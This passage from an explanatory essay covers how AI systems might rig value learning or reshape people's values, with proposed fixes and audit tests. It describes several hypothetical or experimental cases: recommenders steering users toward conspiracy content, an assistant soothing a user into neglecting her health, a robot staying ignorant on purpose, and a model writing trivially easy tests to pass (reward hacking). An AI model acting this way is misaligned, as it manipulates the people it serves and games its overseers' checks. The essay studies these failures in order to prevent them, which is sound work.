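A riggable process can also lead the AI to accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career results. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from asking the father. If we score both choices by the banking reward, asking her yields 9 and asking him yields 10. By the medical reward, asking her yields 0 and asking him yields 1. Asking her is therefore worse by both rewards, yet the child would do so for any penalty below 9.

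An optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never accepts a guaranteed loss. With a riggable process, whether it does depends on the rewards. Armstrong and colleagues prove that one can reassign the rewards in any riggable process, leaving its structure unchanged, so that the best policy accepts a guaranteed loss.

It can be hard to tell by intuition which learning processes are riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that wants to know whether humans prefer cake or death and can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. The AI can rig a process that sounds sensible, in which it works out which guard is truthful and, once certain, obeys that guard's answer. If it expects to hear "cake" and finds death easier to provide, it can avoid ever becoming certain, or force the truthful guard to say "death". It cannot rig the result if it asks a guard at random straight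 away and obeys the answer, but it then gives people the wrong thing half the time.

### What people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by using the answers that people would have given if the AI had behaved differently. In the envelope example, the AI would maximise the goal that someone would have written if nobody had turned the AI on. It can still put its own note in the envelope, but doing so tells it nothing about what the person would have written. If π₀ is the default policy that the AI imagines having followed, the probability of each reward function in environment μ is

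P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h).

The researchers tested this on a small grid. A simulated robot starts between a pile of money, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east, and most moves cost 0.1. An ordinary robot gives the two careers equal weight until it asks a parent, then adopts the career that parent names. A counterfactual robot adopts the career the mother would have named if it had followed its default policy of going straight to her. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct when they compared the two robots.

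| Parents' answers | Counterfactual robot | Ordinary robot by its own score | Ordinary robot by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both "doctor" | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Independent | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| Always the same, either career equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the ordinary robot wastes four moves visiting the mother to hear an answer it can already predict. When both would say "doctor", it avoids both parents and takes the money, because it scores higher by leaving the question unanswered than by hearing "doctor". When their answers are independent, it asks the father because he is nearer.

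The counterfactual robot could hardly fail this test, since the researchers defined the right career as the one that robot would learn. If its default policy had been to visit the father, his answer would have counted instead, so whoever chooses the default helps to choose the values. The experiments are more informative about the ordinary robot, because they show that a standard learning algorithm learns by trial and error both to ask pointless questions and to stay ignorant deliberately.

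The AI also has to estimate what people would have said if it had not acted. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that it can learn to do this if people's answers have stable causes that work the same way whether or not the AI acts. That assumption may be reasonable for the coming week. But after serving a woman for ten years, an assistant would have to estimate what her values would be if she had never had an assistant, and it could not check its estimate by asking her.

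The same paper points out that the AI may ignore a person's real change of mind if it would not have happened under the default policy. For example, if an honest conversation with her assistant persuades Alice to stop eating meat, the assistant might keep ordering it. The AI still has an incentive to learn more about people's preferences, which could lead it to interrogate them forcefully.

The AI could instead treat people's values as hidden facts and their answers as evidence. It would then learn little from an answer it knows it has distorted. But it never observes the values directly, so its designers have to specify how people's answers depend on their values. If the designers assume that frightened people answer as accurately as calm ones, the AI will learn the wrong values from people it has frightened.

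Even an uninfluenceable learning process can leave the AI with a reason to manipulate people. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines an AI that is always rewarded for how much a person smiles. It has nothing left to learn about its goal, so it cannot rig the learning process, but it can increase its reward by giving her a drug that makes her smile. Real-time reward has the same fault, since it scores Bob's life by a single fixed rule and led his AI to convert him.

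### Removing the reason to steer

Designers can try to remove this incentive directly. *Agent Incentives* (2021) tests for it with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. An AI can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from the AI's decision, through that thing, to the AI's reward. A recommender rewarded for clicks can have an incentive to control users' opinions, because the posts it shows affect their opinions and their opinions affect what they click.

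The paper's solution is to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it gains nothing by changing those opinions. But the recommender can still exploit the model's mistakes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites evidence that when a system optimises too hard against a learned reward model, it stops doing well by the standard the model was meant to represent.

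Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, develop a more general method, which includes the counterfactual one as a special case. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and if deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are one example. The AI scores an action a by

U(a, Z_ā),

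which is the total reward if the action has all its usual effects except those on the delicate state Z. For scoring purposes, Z develops as it would have under a default action ā.

In their example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a man is standing on the short path, and the agent would have to push him into the river to get past. An ordinary agent pushes him. If the man's position is delicate, the agent scores its plans as if he will stay where he is, so it takes the long path. It will still take the short path if he falls in for some other reason. When the researchers made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed him in by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43.

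Suppose Bob's AI treats his state of mind as delicate and assumes that it will stay as it is. The AI then doesn't show him conspiracy videos while he is in his natural state, because he hates them. If a friend converts him, the AI will show him the videos. The method does less for Derek, because the AI would still push him into poetry and change his mind as a side effect.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore require delicate states to be "stable", meaning that an AI with no incentive to influence them is unlikely to harm them by accident. They tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy in the recommendations. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing users the same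 topics. Someone also has to decide which states count as delicate. The researchers protected users' preferences but not their loyalty to the service, because they considered it fair for a service to earn loyalty by serving people well.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach, training the AI to maximise only the reward for its current action. That reward combines the action's immediate result with an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The AI then has no incentive to influence how people will judge its later actions.

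The researchers, at Google DeepMind, tested this with a language model that first wrote tests and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. With the researchers' method, it scored lower on its own tests but much higher on a separate set of good tests. An assistant that first shapes what a person wants and then earns a reward for satisfying her resembles the model given ordinary training.

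The method does not stop an AI from flattering people in a single reply, or from misleading the overseer about its current action. It also depends on the overseer's foresight. An overseer who did not realise that a year of soothing would make Alice indifferent to her health might approve each soothing remark. But her indifference would not reinforce the soothing, because her later satisfaction would not count towards the AI's reward.

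### When people have not made up their minds

All these methods work best if there is already a fact about what a person values, or would have valued. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people often construct a preference only when someone asks for it. For example, their preferences can depend on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or price them.

An AI that chooses how to ask a question may therefore be in the same position as the child choosing which parent to ask. If it can predict that a woman will favour one job when she chooses between two and the other when she rates each, it can rig the result by choosing how to ask. If it can't predict her answers, the process may be unriggable, but there may still be no fact about which answer is right. Asking both ways would at least reveal the disagreement, though someone would then have to decide what to do about it.

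Methods that infer people's goals from their behaviour usually assume that people act almost optimally, so such a method might infer that a beginner who keeps losing her queen at chess wants to lose it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the goals of someone who is still learning to act well. It proves guarantees for some methods and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. But the beginner wants to win throughout, whereas someone who is still deciding whether she likes chess has no settled goal to infer.

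*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models a person whose preferences can change between rounds. In each round, she knows what she wants, the AI sees only what she does, and both receive the same reward. If both follow the paper's learning rules, their average reward over many rounds is at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. This guarantee requires all her preferences to be fixed before the first round, so the AI cannot influence them.

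Without that condition, the guarantee fails. Suppose the person can have any of three preferences but has only two signals to tell the AI which one it is. An adversary who picks each preference after seeing the previous rounds can hold the person and the AI to a success rate of one half, however long they play, while the best fixed code would have succeeded at least two-thirds of the time. The proof shows that a guarantee for preferences that change on their own need not hold for preferences that respond to the AI. It doesn't show that assistants will fail, because real people's values don't change in whatever way would most confuse their assistants.

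Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make it unriggable, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking someone. Yet people who are still forming their values need to be able to correct the process. The researchers suggest looking for a compromise that is "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify. One modest step would be for someone other than the AI to decide when to ask people about their values and how to word the questions.

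## How to choose which values to specify

Even if an AI could learn people's values without steering them, its designers would have to decide which values it should serve. Tom, for example, loves his daughter far more than he cares about any stranger's child. The AI could serve Tom's values as they are, or the values he would have after years of reading and thought. It could also follow a philosopher's list of what is good for people, or the result of a public vote.

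In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) sort candidate values by how one would specify them. Some are psychological facts, such as people's preferences, and some are the output of a procedure, such as a referendum. Others use moral concepts, either directly, as in "act with compassion and wisdom", or indirectly, as in "do whatever the true moral theory recommends", which leaves the AI to work out what that theory is.

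Dale and Saad discuss which values an AI's behaviour should reflect. But a maximiser can meet any of these targets either by treating Tom as the target requires or by changing Tom until he fits it.

| Candidate | How designers would obtain it | What a maximiser would do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Values as they are | Surveys, choices and ratings | Give Tom what he wants now, and discourage him from changing his mind |
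| Values after reflection | A prediction of what a better-informed Tom would want | Act on the prediction, or change Tom until he agrees with it |
| Objective goods | A list written by philosophers, psychologists or lawyers | Supply the cheapest version of each good, and make Tom want it |
| A public decision | A vote or a deliberation | Steer the voters beforehand, if it can |
| A weighted mix | A weight for each moral theory | Favour whichever theory claims the most is at stake |
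| No target values | Rules protecting Tom's ability to form his own | Pursue its other goals in any way the rules allow |

### Values as they are

According to Dale and Saad, most technical proposals assume that an AI should satisfy human preferences. One attraction is that social scientists already know how to measure preferences, and machine learning can extract them from data.

The main objection to having an AI serve human preferences is that many preferences are bad. Some people are sadists, and whole societies have wanted terrible things. An AI that served the voters of a slave-owning society, for example, might have made slavery more efficient. Dale and Saad think humanity's moral record suggests that an AI serving human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

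The right target may depend on what the AI can affect. Dale and Saad allow that it may be fine for a personal assistant to follow its user's preferences if it can significantly affect only her. A system that could shape humanity's whole future should not depend on one person's whims. Many systems fall between these cases. For example, an assistant with millions of users may affect each of them only in private and still change what their society values.

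### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wished to be. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. In his proposal, the AI should act where these extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. He illustrated the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helpful person who knew this would hand him box B.

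This partly answers the worry about humanity's moral record, since a slave-owner who fully understood what his slaves suffered might not have wanted to own them. Yudkowsky meant it as a guide to what the AI should do, not as a set of values to instil in people. But an AI scored on how well Tom's life suits his reflective self would still have a reason to change him. If that self would spend every evening studying, the AI would score higher if Tom enjoyed studying than if he kept watching football. The objective resembles privileged reward, with the final say going to a self that is only predicted.

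The prediction is also hard to make precise, because people can reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they hear first. An AI that simulates Tom's reflection can therefore partly choose his conclusions, like the child who could choose which parent to ask. One precaution is for the AI to simulate many courses of reflection and act only on conclusions that Tom reaches in nearly all of them. Suppose Tom still values honesty at the end of 99 courses out of 100 but gives up meat in only 50. The AI would then treat honesty as settled and leave his diet alone. This precaution is sensible, but it provides no guidance on the questions people argue about most. It also fails if nearly every course leads Tom to the same persuasive mistake.

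### When reflection overturns what people are sure of

Evolutionary debunking arguments are a hard test for any target based on reflection. Dale and Saad explain them with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any justification for it. In a debunking argument, natural selection plays the role of the pill. The argument is that evolution shaped our values without tracking moral truth, so our values are unjustified.

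Some of these arguments count against only certain values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoistic values but not universal benevolence. Others have argued similarly against the desire for retribution and favouring our own species. The same reasoning seems to count against Tom's love for his daughter, since natural selection would favour parents who put their own children first whether or not they ought to.

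Suppose a better-informed Tom would conclude that his daughter has no special claim on him. An AI acting on the values he would then hold might give her university fund to children in greater need. If the actual Tom objected, it might gradually make him love her less. Either would horrify most parents, and many would say that a procedure with this result must be faulty, however careful the reasoning.

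They could be right, since the arguments are very controversial. Some philosophers reject them on the ground that they would discredit too many of our other beliefs. But Dale and Saad point out that even an unsound debunking argument could cause trouble, because an AI might change its values in response to it. They also imagine an engineer whose values are correct but whose evidence misleadingly suggests that evolution has debunked them. It seems wrong for her to build those values into an AI as if she had never seen the evidence.

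Telling the AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, would not help if the most sweeping debunking argument were correct, because choosing this instruction is itself a value judgement, and evolution would have shaped that too. Dale and Saad consider such sweeping arguments the least plausible kind, since an argument that would overthrow most of what we believe gives us some reason to doubt the argument instead. Narrower arguments are harder to dismiss. For instance, one that discredited our belief in the special status of humans could leave us unsure how much humans matter compared with AIs, and so unsure how to instruct a maximiser that could create new minds.

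The philosopher Sharon Street avoids the problem by denying that moral facts are independent of our attitudes. Nobody thinks that history has debunked table manners, because our attitudes settle what good manners are. If morality works similarly, the evolutionary origin of Tom's love does not count against it. But if Tom wants to give up any value that he holds only because of an accident of biology, Street's view would also give him a reason to give up his partiality.

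Reflection is still a useful guide. If an AI predicts that a debunking argument would convince Tom, it could show him the argument and let him think about it. That is much less dangerous than acting on the prediction, because Tom can find a flaw in the argument or decide that he loves his daughter anyway.

### A list of goods

Designers could avoid predicting what anyone would conclude on reflection by starting from a list of things that are good for people. Human rights law already provides one. *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, recommends that Anthropic use this law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, as a basis for interpreting ethical terms that its guidance for Claude leaves undefined. The Declaration covers many of the goods on philosophers' lists, such as education, health and family life, though it is not a theory of well-being.

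People often object that such lists impose their writers' idea of a good life on everyone else. This objection applies less to a rights list than to a philosopher's list, because a rights list protects people's access to goods without requiring anyone to want them. For example, Tom has a right to take part in cultural life, but he doesn't have to use it.

If the AI counts how much culture people enjoy, it has a reason to give Tom a taste for opera. It has no such reason if it counts only the culture available to him, but then its score would be just as high in a town where nobody ever used the library.

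### Dividing the weight among theories

Designers who cannot decide between moral theories could weight each one by their confidence in it. Suppose they are 80% confident that Tom may put his daughter first and 20% confident that he should care about all children equally. Leaving him alone scores 0 on both theories. Making him impartial scores −100 on the first and 300 on the second, for a weighted total of 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 300 = −20. This is below 0, so the AI leaves him alone.

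Now suppose the second theory counts every child whom an impartial Tom might help over his lifetime, and scores the change at 1,000. The total becomes −80 + 200 = 120, and the AI changes him. The designers think this theory is probably false, but it determines the outcome because its score is so large.

Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach, which could prevent this. In the version philosophers usually discuss, each theory gets delegates in proportion to our confidence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote. With 80 of the 100 seats, the delegates who support Tom's partiality can block any attempt to change him, however much value changing him would have under the other theories.

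Under simple majority rule, the delegates for a theory with 51 seats could also win every vote and ignore everyone else. One remedy is to have the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide each question, with each theory's chance of winning equal to its share of the seats. That chance gives the impartial delegates something to trade, so they might agree to leave Tom's love for his daughter alone if the AI tells him about effective charities.

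Someone still has to decide how many seats each theory gets. If the seats followed the public's confidence in each theory, a maximiser would gain by persuading people of whichever theory was easiest to satisfy. Designers could prevent this by fixing the allocation in advance, but a fixed allocation would preserve their mistakes.

### Asking the public

A fair public procedure appeals to people who think no company or philosopher has the authority to choose values for everyone. Researchers have tried several such procedures on a small scale, but only to decide how chatbots should behave.

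In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants cast more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, a written set of principles for training a model. About half of its content overlapped with Anthropic's constitution, and it placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. A model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about equally well at language and mathematics.

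Voting shows which views are popular but not why people hold them. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried a different method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to divisive requests, including one from a girl considering an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to in such a case, and summarised the answer as a value. Participants then read stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser.

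The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", a network whose arrows point towards the values people considered wiser. A value that few participants began with can therefore rank above a popular one. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and about as many thought the final graph was fair even if their own value did not rank highest. That is impressive for a topic like abortion. But an AI helped participants put their values into words, and a system with a stake in the result could use the same interviews to influence them.

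OpenAI compared the public's judgements with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people around the world ranked chatbot replies, and a model ranked the same replies by how well they followed the Spec. OpenAI reports that people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They agreed most about honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was most common on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

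OpenAI adopted some of the changes from this exercise. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that earlier pilot studies with about 1,000 people had also led to changes, though those participants were not representative of the wider public. In both cases OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to act on. The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, so people might have agreed with the Spec itself at a different rate.

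People who agree on how a chatbot should behave may still disagree about what people should come to value. An old objection to putting the second question to a public vote is that a majority could decide to change a minority's religion. Supporters of public procedures can reply that a constitution could protect such matters from any vote, as many countries' constitutions do. Which values the AI instils would then depend largely on what the constitution protects.

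### Recording the reasons behind a value

Designers have to write their chosen target in a form that an AI can use. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that the two usual forms leave out too much. One is a ranking of preferences, which omits people's reasons, as the two diners' identical salad orders did. It also doesn't distinguish an addict's choices from anyone else's.

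The other form is ordinary text, such as a constitution or the Model Spec, which the AI has to interpret. Edelman and colleagues object that such text has no agreed structure for values, so it can include slogans and gives unreliable results in new situations. For example, an AI moderator told to ban slurs may ban members of a minority who are reclaiming one.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions that include a value's reasons and its connections to other values. Such a model might record that Alice values her health in order to be there for her children. The researchers want these models to separate lasting values from fads, tastes and addictions, and to represent shared values, such as trust within a community, as well as individual ones. The models should also help an AI apply old values to new cases. One existing approach, also used in the moral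 graph, describes a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing.

A thick model would make some manipulation easier to detect. If Alice's assistant soothed her until she stopped caring about her health, a bare ranking would show only that she now preferred burgers. The thick model would show that her children still needed her and that nothing had replaced her reason for staying well. This works only if the assistant cannot rewrite the reasons as well.

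Edelman and colleagues compare their approach to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what people say. The comparison slightly understates the approach's influence, because somebody has to decide whether a man's devotion to his football club is a value or a taste, and that decision affects how strongly the AI protects it. But rankings have a similar problem. Edelman and colleagues point out that to find out whether a woman values integrity, a researcher has to ask about particular trade-offs, such as truthfulness against kindness, and must already have some idea of what integrity involves. Thick models at least make such assumptions visible, but they remain mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

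### What two companies have written

Most AI companies rely on text for now, and two of the best-known documents come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies had little independent advice on how to write these documents until *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) offered some.

Anthropic describes the new constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 as a crucial part of training, but warns that Claude may not always live up to it (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as to what they want now, and to respect their right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". Claude should not flatter users or encourage them to depend on it against their interests. Reliance is acceptable only if users would endorse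 it on reflection. For example, a user who just wants working code may be happy never to learn programming.

To avoid imposing one idea of the good life, Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life. They list flattery, manipulation, fostering isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. The assistant that soothed Alice behaved badly by this standard. But they also want people to leave their conversations "feeling better off", and Alice did. If Claude tried only to maximise that feeling, it would have a reason to soothe her. Askell and Carlsmith guard against this by asking Claude to weigh many considerations together, which also makes its behaviour harder to predict than if it followed a rule.

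OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

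The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec addresses acting on what people would want after reflection. OpenAI warns, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model should consider how a user might respond to new information or more time to think, and may point out that he could regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what he will eventually decide as a decision he has already made, so the prediction does not give it permission to act.

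OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also sets firm limits, which the company calls red lines. OpenAI said it would not allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that these principles did not change in the 2026 revision. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do little to show a model how to handle hard cases.

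Alice is a hard case for both documents. Under either, an assistant would warn her about the burger and then, in most circumstances, let her have it. Both also rely on what she would think on reflection, but neither settles what to do if earlier conversations with the assistant have already changed how she reflects.

Neither company lists values that its AI should instil in people. Both documents mostly limit the AI's influence, though they are not neutral. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to encourage genuine connection, support people's growth, and care that someone who relies on it emotionally has other support. OpenAI wants its models to make people more capable of choosing for themselves. Most users would probably welcome these mild aims, but a hermit might object to being encouraged to connect with others, and someone who prefers to obey a religious teacher might object to OpenAI's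 aim.

### Leaving people's values alone

A purer version of this approach would set no target values and only protect people's ability to form their own. Ammann's argument about legitimate value change lends some support to this, since she judges a change by how it comes about rather than where it leads. Designers would need criteria for legitimacy but no theory of what people ought to care about.

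This approach would leave bad values in place, including a sadist's, but an AI could still argue with him and refuse to help him hurt anyone. A more difficult objection is that protecting reflection favours a way of life in which people examine and choose their values, and many people would rather inherit a faith than choose one. The best reply is that people who reflect can reach almost any conclusion. For example, a nun can think about her vows every year and renew them each time. This reply does not satisfy people who consider doubt itself a sin, so even the most hands-off option is biased against their values.

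The protection would also fail if the AI tried to maximise it. Suppose the designers measured people's ability to form their own values by how many alternatives each person had seriously considered. An AI maximising that number would keep Tom deliberating forever about whether to love his daughter. Protection of this kind has to limit what the AI does in pursuit of other goals, which raises the question of whether designers need the AI to maximise anything.

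### Limits and good-enough targets

An AI that satisfices stops when the result is good enough. The woman in the earlier example gets 60 units of satisfaction a year with her current values, and would get 95 if the AI made her content with little or 100 if it made her a yes-man. The AI can leave her values alone if its target is 50, but it can reach a target of 80 only by changing them, so whoever sets the target also decides whether she keeps her values.

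A low target is not completely safe either. Suppose bad luck would push her below 50 in one year out of ten with her current values, but in only one year out of a thousand if she were a yes-man. An AI that maximised the chance of reaching 50 would make her a yes-man. An AI that was indifferent between all plans that reached the target might do so too. Its designers would have to specify that, among those plans, it should prefer the one that changes her least.

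Limits on how an AI may influence people help because people can agree that it should not drug anyone into contentment, even if they disagree about what a good life is. But a maximiser will use whatever influence the limits allow. If it may shift a person's values by one point a year, it will choose the shift that raises its score most. The limits make the damage smaller and slower, but the AI still has a reason to prefer some values to others.

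OpenAI does not ask its models to maximise well-being. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. The models should instead follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, in that order of authority. An assistant built this way needs no theory of what a user should value as long as the user asks it to book flights or check a tax return.

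The question of which values to encourage comes up again when Tom asks the assistant what he ought to care about, or asks it to help bring up his daughter. She is four, so she has few settled values for the assistant to respect, and any bedtime story it picks will encourage some values more than others. Unless Tom chooses the stories himself, the developer's defaults will determine which values those are.

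## How to audit a specification of human values

A parent can read an assistant's bedtime stories before a child hears them, but can't check everything the assistant's developer has specified. An independent auditor could, and would need to examine the specification, the values the AI system acts on after training, and the values of the people who use it. All three matter because training can produce a system that departs from a sound specification, and a system that follows its specification faithfully can still change its users in ways nobody intended.

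### Testing the specification in simulation

Before anyone uses the system, the auditor can simulate people whose values can change and work out what an AI that maximised the specified score would do to them. The simplest test runs the simulation twice, once with the AI acting and once with it doing nothing, and compares the values people end up with.

Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy a man's initial preferences, which include some unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot encourages those habits, even if he would have come to question them without it. An auditor who compared his values before and after he used the chatbot would see no change and might conclude that it was harmless. To detect the effect, the auditor has to compare him with a simulated version of himself who never used the chatbot.

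A difference from the inaction baseline is not a fault in itself, since a good therapist would also make a difference. The auditor should compare how well the AI could score on people's new values with how well it could score on the values they would have had without it. If the changes consistently lead to values on which the AI scores higher, the specification probably rewards it for choosing people's values. The auditor should settle on a baseline before running the simulation, because the choice can decide the result. Carroll and colleagues recommend extra caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

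The auditor can also ask whether every self that the AI could bring about would accept its plan over inaction, which is the condition behind ParetoUD. Many useful plans fail this test, so a failure should lead to a closer look, not an automatic ban. The simulation can list the selves who object, and a person can decide which objections matter. An objection from a future self who has recovered and regrets the lost years deserves more attention than one from a self that only brainwashing could produce.

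### The rescaling test

Another test detects whether an AI picks people's values by how well it can score on them. Rescaling a person's scores does not change what she prefers, so it should not change how an AI treats her if the AI knows her values and cannot change them. The auditor rescales the scores for one set of values, runs the simulation again and checks whether the AI behaves differently. If it does, it is probably choosing her values by their scores.

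Suppose an AI scores 60 a year if it leaves a man's values alone. It could instead make him care only about keeping a lamp lit, which the AI can do 90% of the time, or only about keeping a garden free of weeds, which it can do 80% of the time. Success at one is independent of success at the other, and a full year of success at either scores 100. The AI could also make him a yes-man. The table ignores any loss from changing him.

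| What the AI does | Original scores | Garden scores multiplied by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 60 | 60 |
| Makes him a lamp fanatic | 90 | 90 |
| Makes him a garden fanatic | 80 | 120 |
| Makes him a yes-man | 98 | 138 |

The specification would fail the test if the AI could produce only fanatics, because it would produce a lamp fanatic with the original scores and a garden fanatic after the rescaling. But if the AI can produce a yes-man, it does so in both cases, and the specification passes. The yes-man gives the AI whatever the better fanatic would, plus a substitute when that goal is out of reach, so he still ranks first when the auditor multiplies either goal's scores by any positive number. Rescaling the man's current values might not expose the change either, because a complete yes-man would go along with those too.

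To catch this, the auditor also has to check what the yes-man agrees to. In the example, the AI would propose the lamp first with the original scores and the garden first after the rescaling. But if one goal is so easy that the AI proposes it on every scale the auditor tries, this comparison won't reveal the problem. The auditor can check more directly by offering the simulated man two opposite proposals and seeing whether he accepts both.

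An AI can fail the rescaling test without having the fault the test is meant to detect. If it serves two people, or assigns probabilities to different accounts of what one person wants, rescaling changes how much weight it gives to each person or account. The auditor should therefore begin with one simulated person whose values the AI has been given.

An AI with the fault being tested for can pass the audit if the specification puts all sets of values on a common scale before comparing them, for example by giving the best outcome under each set a score of 100. That step cancels the auditor's multiplication, so the auditor has to multiply the scores after they have been put on the common scale.

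### What behaviour cannot reveal

These simulations need a starting assumption about what people value, which developers often infer from what people do. If the AI will keep learning people's values while serving them, the auditor should check whether it can rig the learning process. Inferring values from behaviour also has a more basic limit, which applies even to an observer who influences nobody.

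Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her irrationality. An observer sees only her behaviour π, where

p(R) = π.

They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. So even a perfect record of what she would do in every situation does not determine what she values. For example, a man who plays a slot machine every evening might fit any of these descriptions:

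| What he wants | How he chooses | How an AI would serve him |
|---|---|---|
| To gamble | Always does what he most wants | Help him gamble |
| Not to gamble | Always does what he least wants | Keep him from gambling |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine | No action is better than another |

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, does not help here, because reversing both the man's wants and his way of choosing gives an explanation about as simple as the original. The explanation in which he wants nothing is also very simple, since it only restates what he does.

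Most people would probably say that he wants to stop but cannot resist. That explanation needs details about how strong the craving is and when he gives in to it to predict his behaviour, so it may well be more complicated than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the conjecture that sensible explanations of human behaviour generally have this problem, but do not prove it.

A reversed explanation can also seem natural. In another of their examples, a poker player holds a full house, and her opponent bets as if he had an even better hand. She calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. A friend could learn more by watching her play when she knew her opponent's cards, but only by assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

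Critics have objected that the same reasoning would discredit physics, since one could always explain the universe by writing its whole history into its starting conditions. But physicists mainly need a theory that predicts correctly, and correct prediction is not enough for an AI, which may predict the gambler perfectly and still help him gamble when he wants to stop. The critics add that the sensible explanation of someone's behaviour might be the simplest. Even then, its exact reverse would be almost as simple.

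In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong writes that the result is not a reason for radical scepticism. People understand one another fairly well because they share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. One such assumption, in Gorman and Armstrong's example, is that someone red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Armstrong hopes that a few labelled examples of preferences and biases might teach an AI enough to learn the rest from psychology papers and fiction.

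Armstrong also describes a less hopeful possibility, that some biases resemble tastes too closely for a few examples to separate them. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Most people would call this a bias, but he argues that it is formally very close to a taste.

No amount of behavioural data can certify a specification, because inferring values from behaviour also requires assumptions. The developer should list these assumptions, including those that programmers add without noticing when they correct "obvious" errors. The auditor can then change one assumption at a time, for example by treating a person's gambling as a compulsion instead of a pleasure. If the specified values change a lot, the developer should at least consult the people concerned.

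Once someone has settled what a person values, Armstrong and Mindermann's framework also provides a measure of manipulation. They say an AI overrides a person's values if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves those values badly. For example, a woman who wants to save money might save £100 a month if the AI does nothing, £20 if it shows her manipulative adverts, and £120 if it reminds her of her budget.

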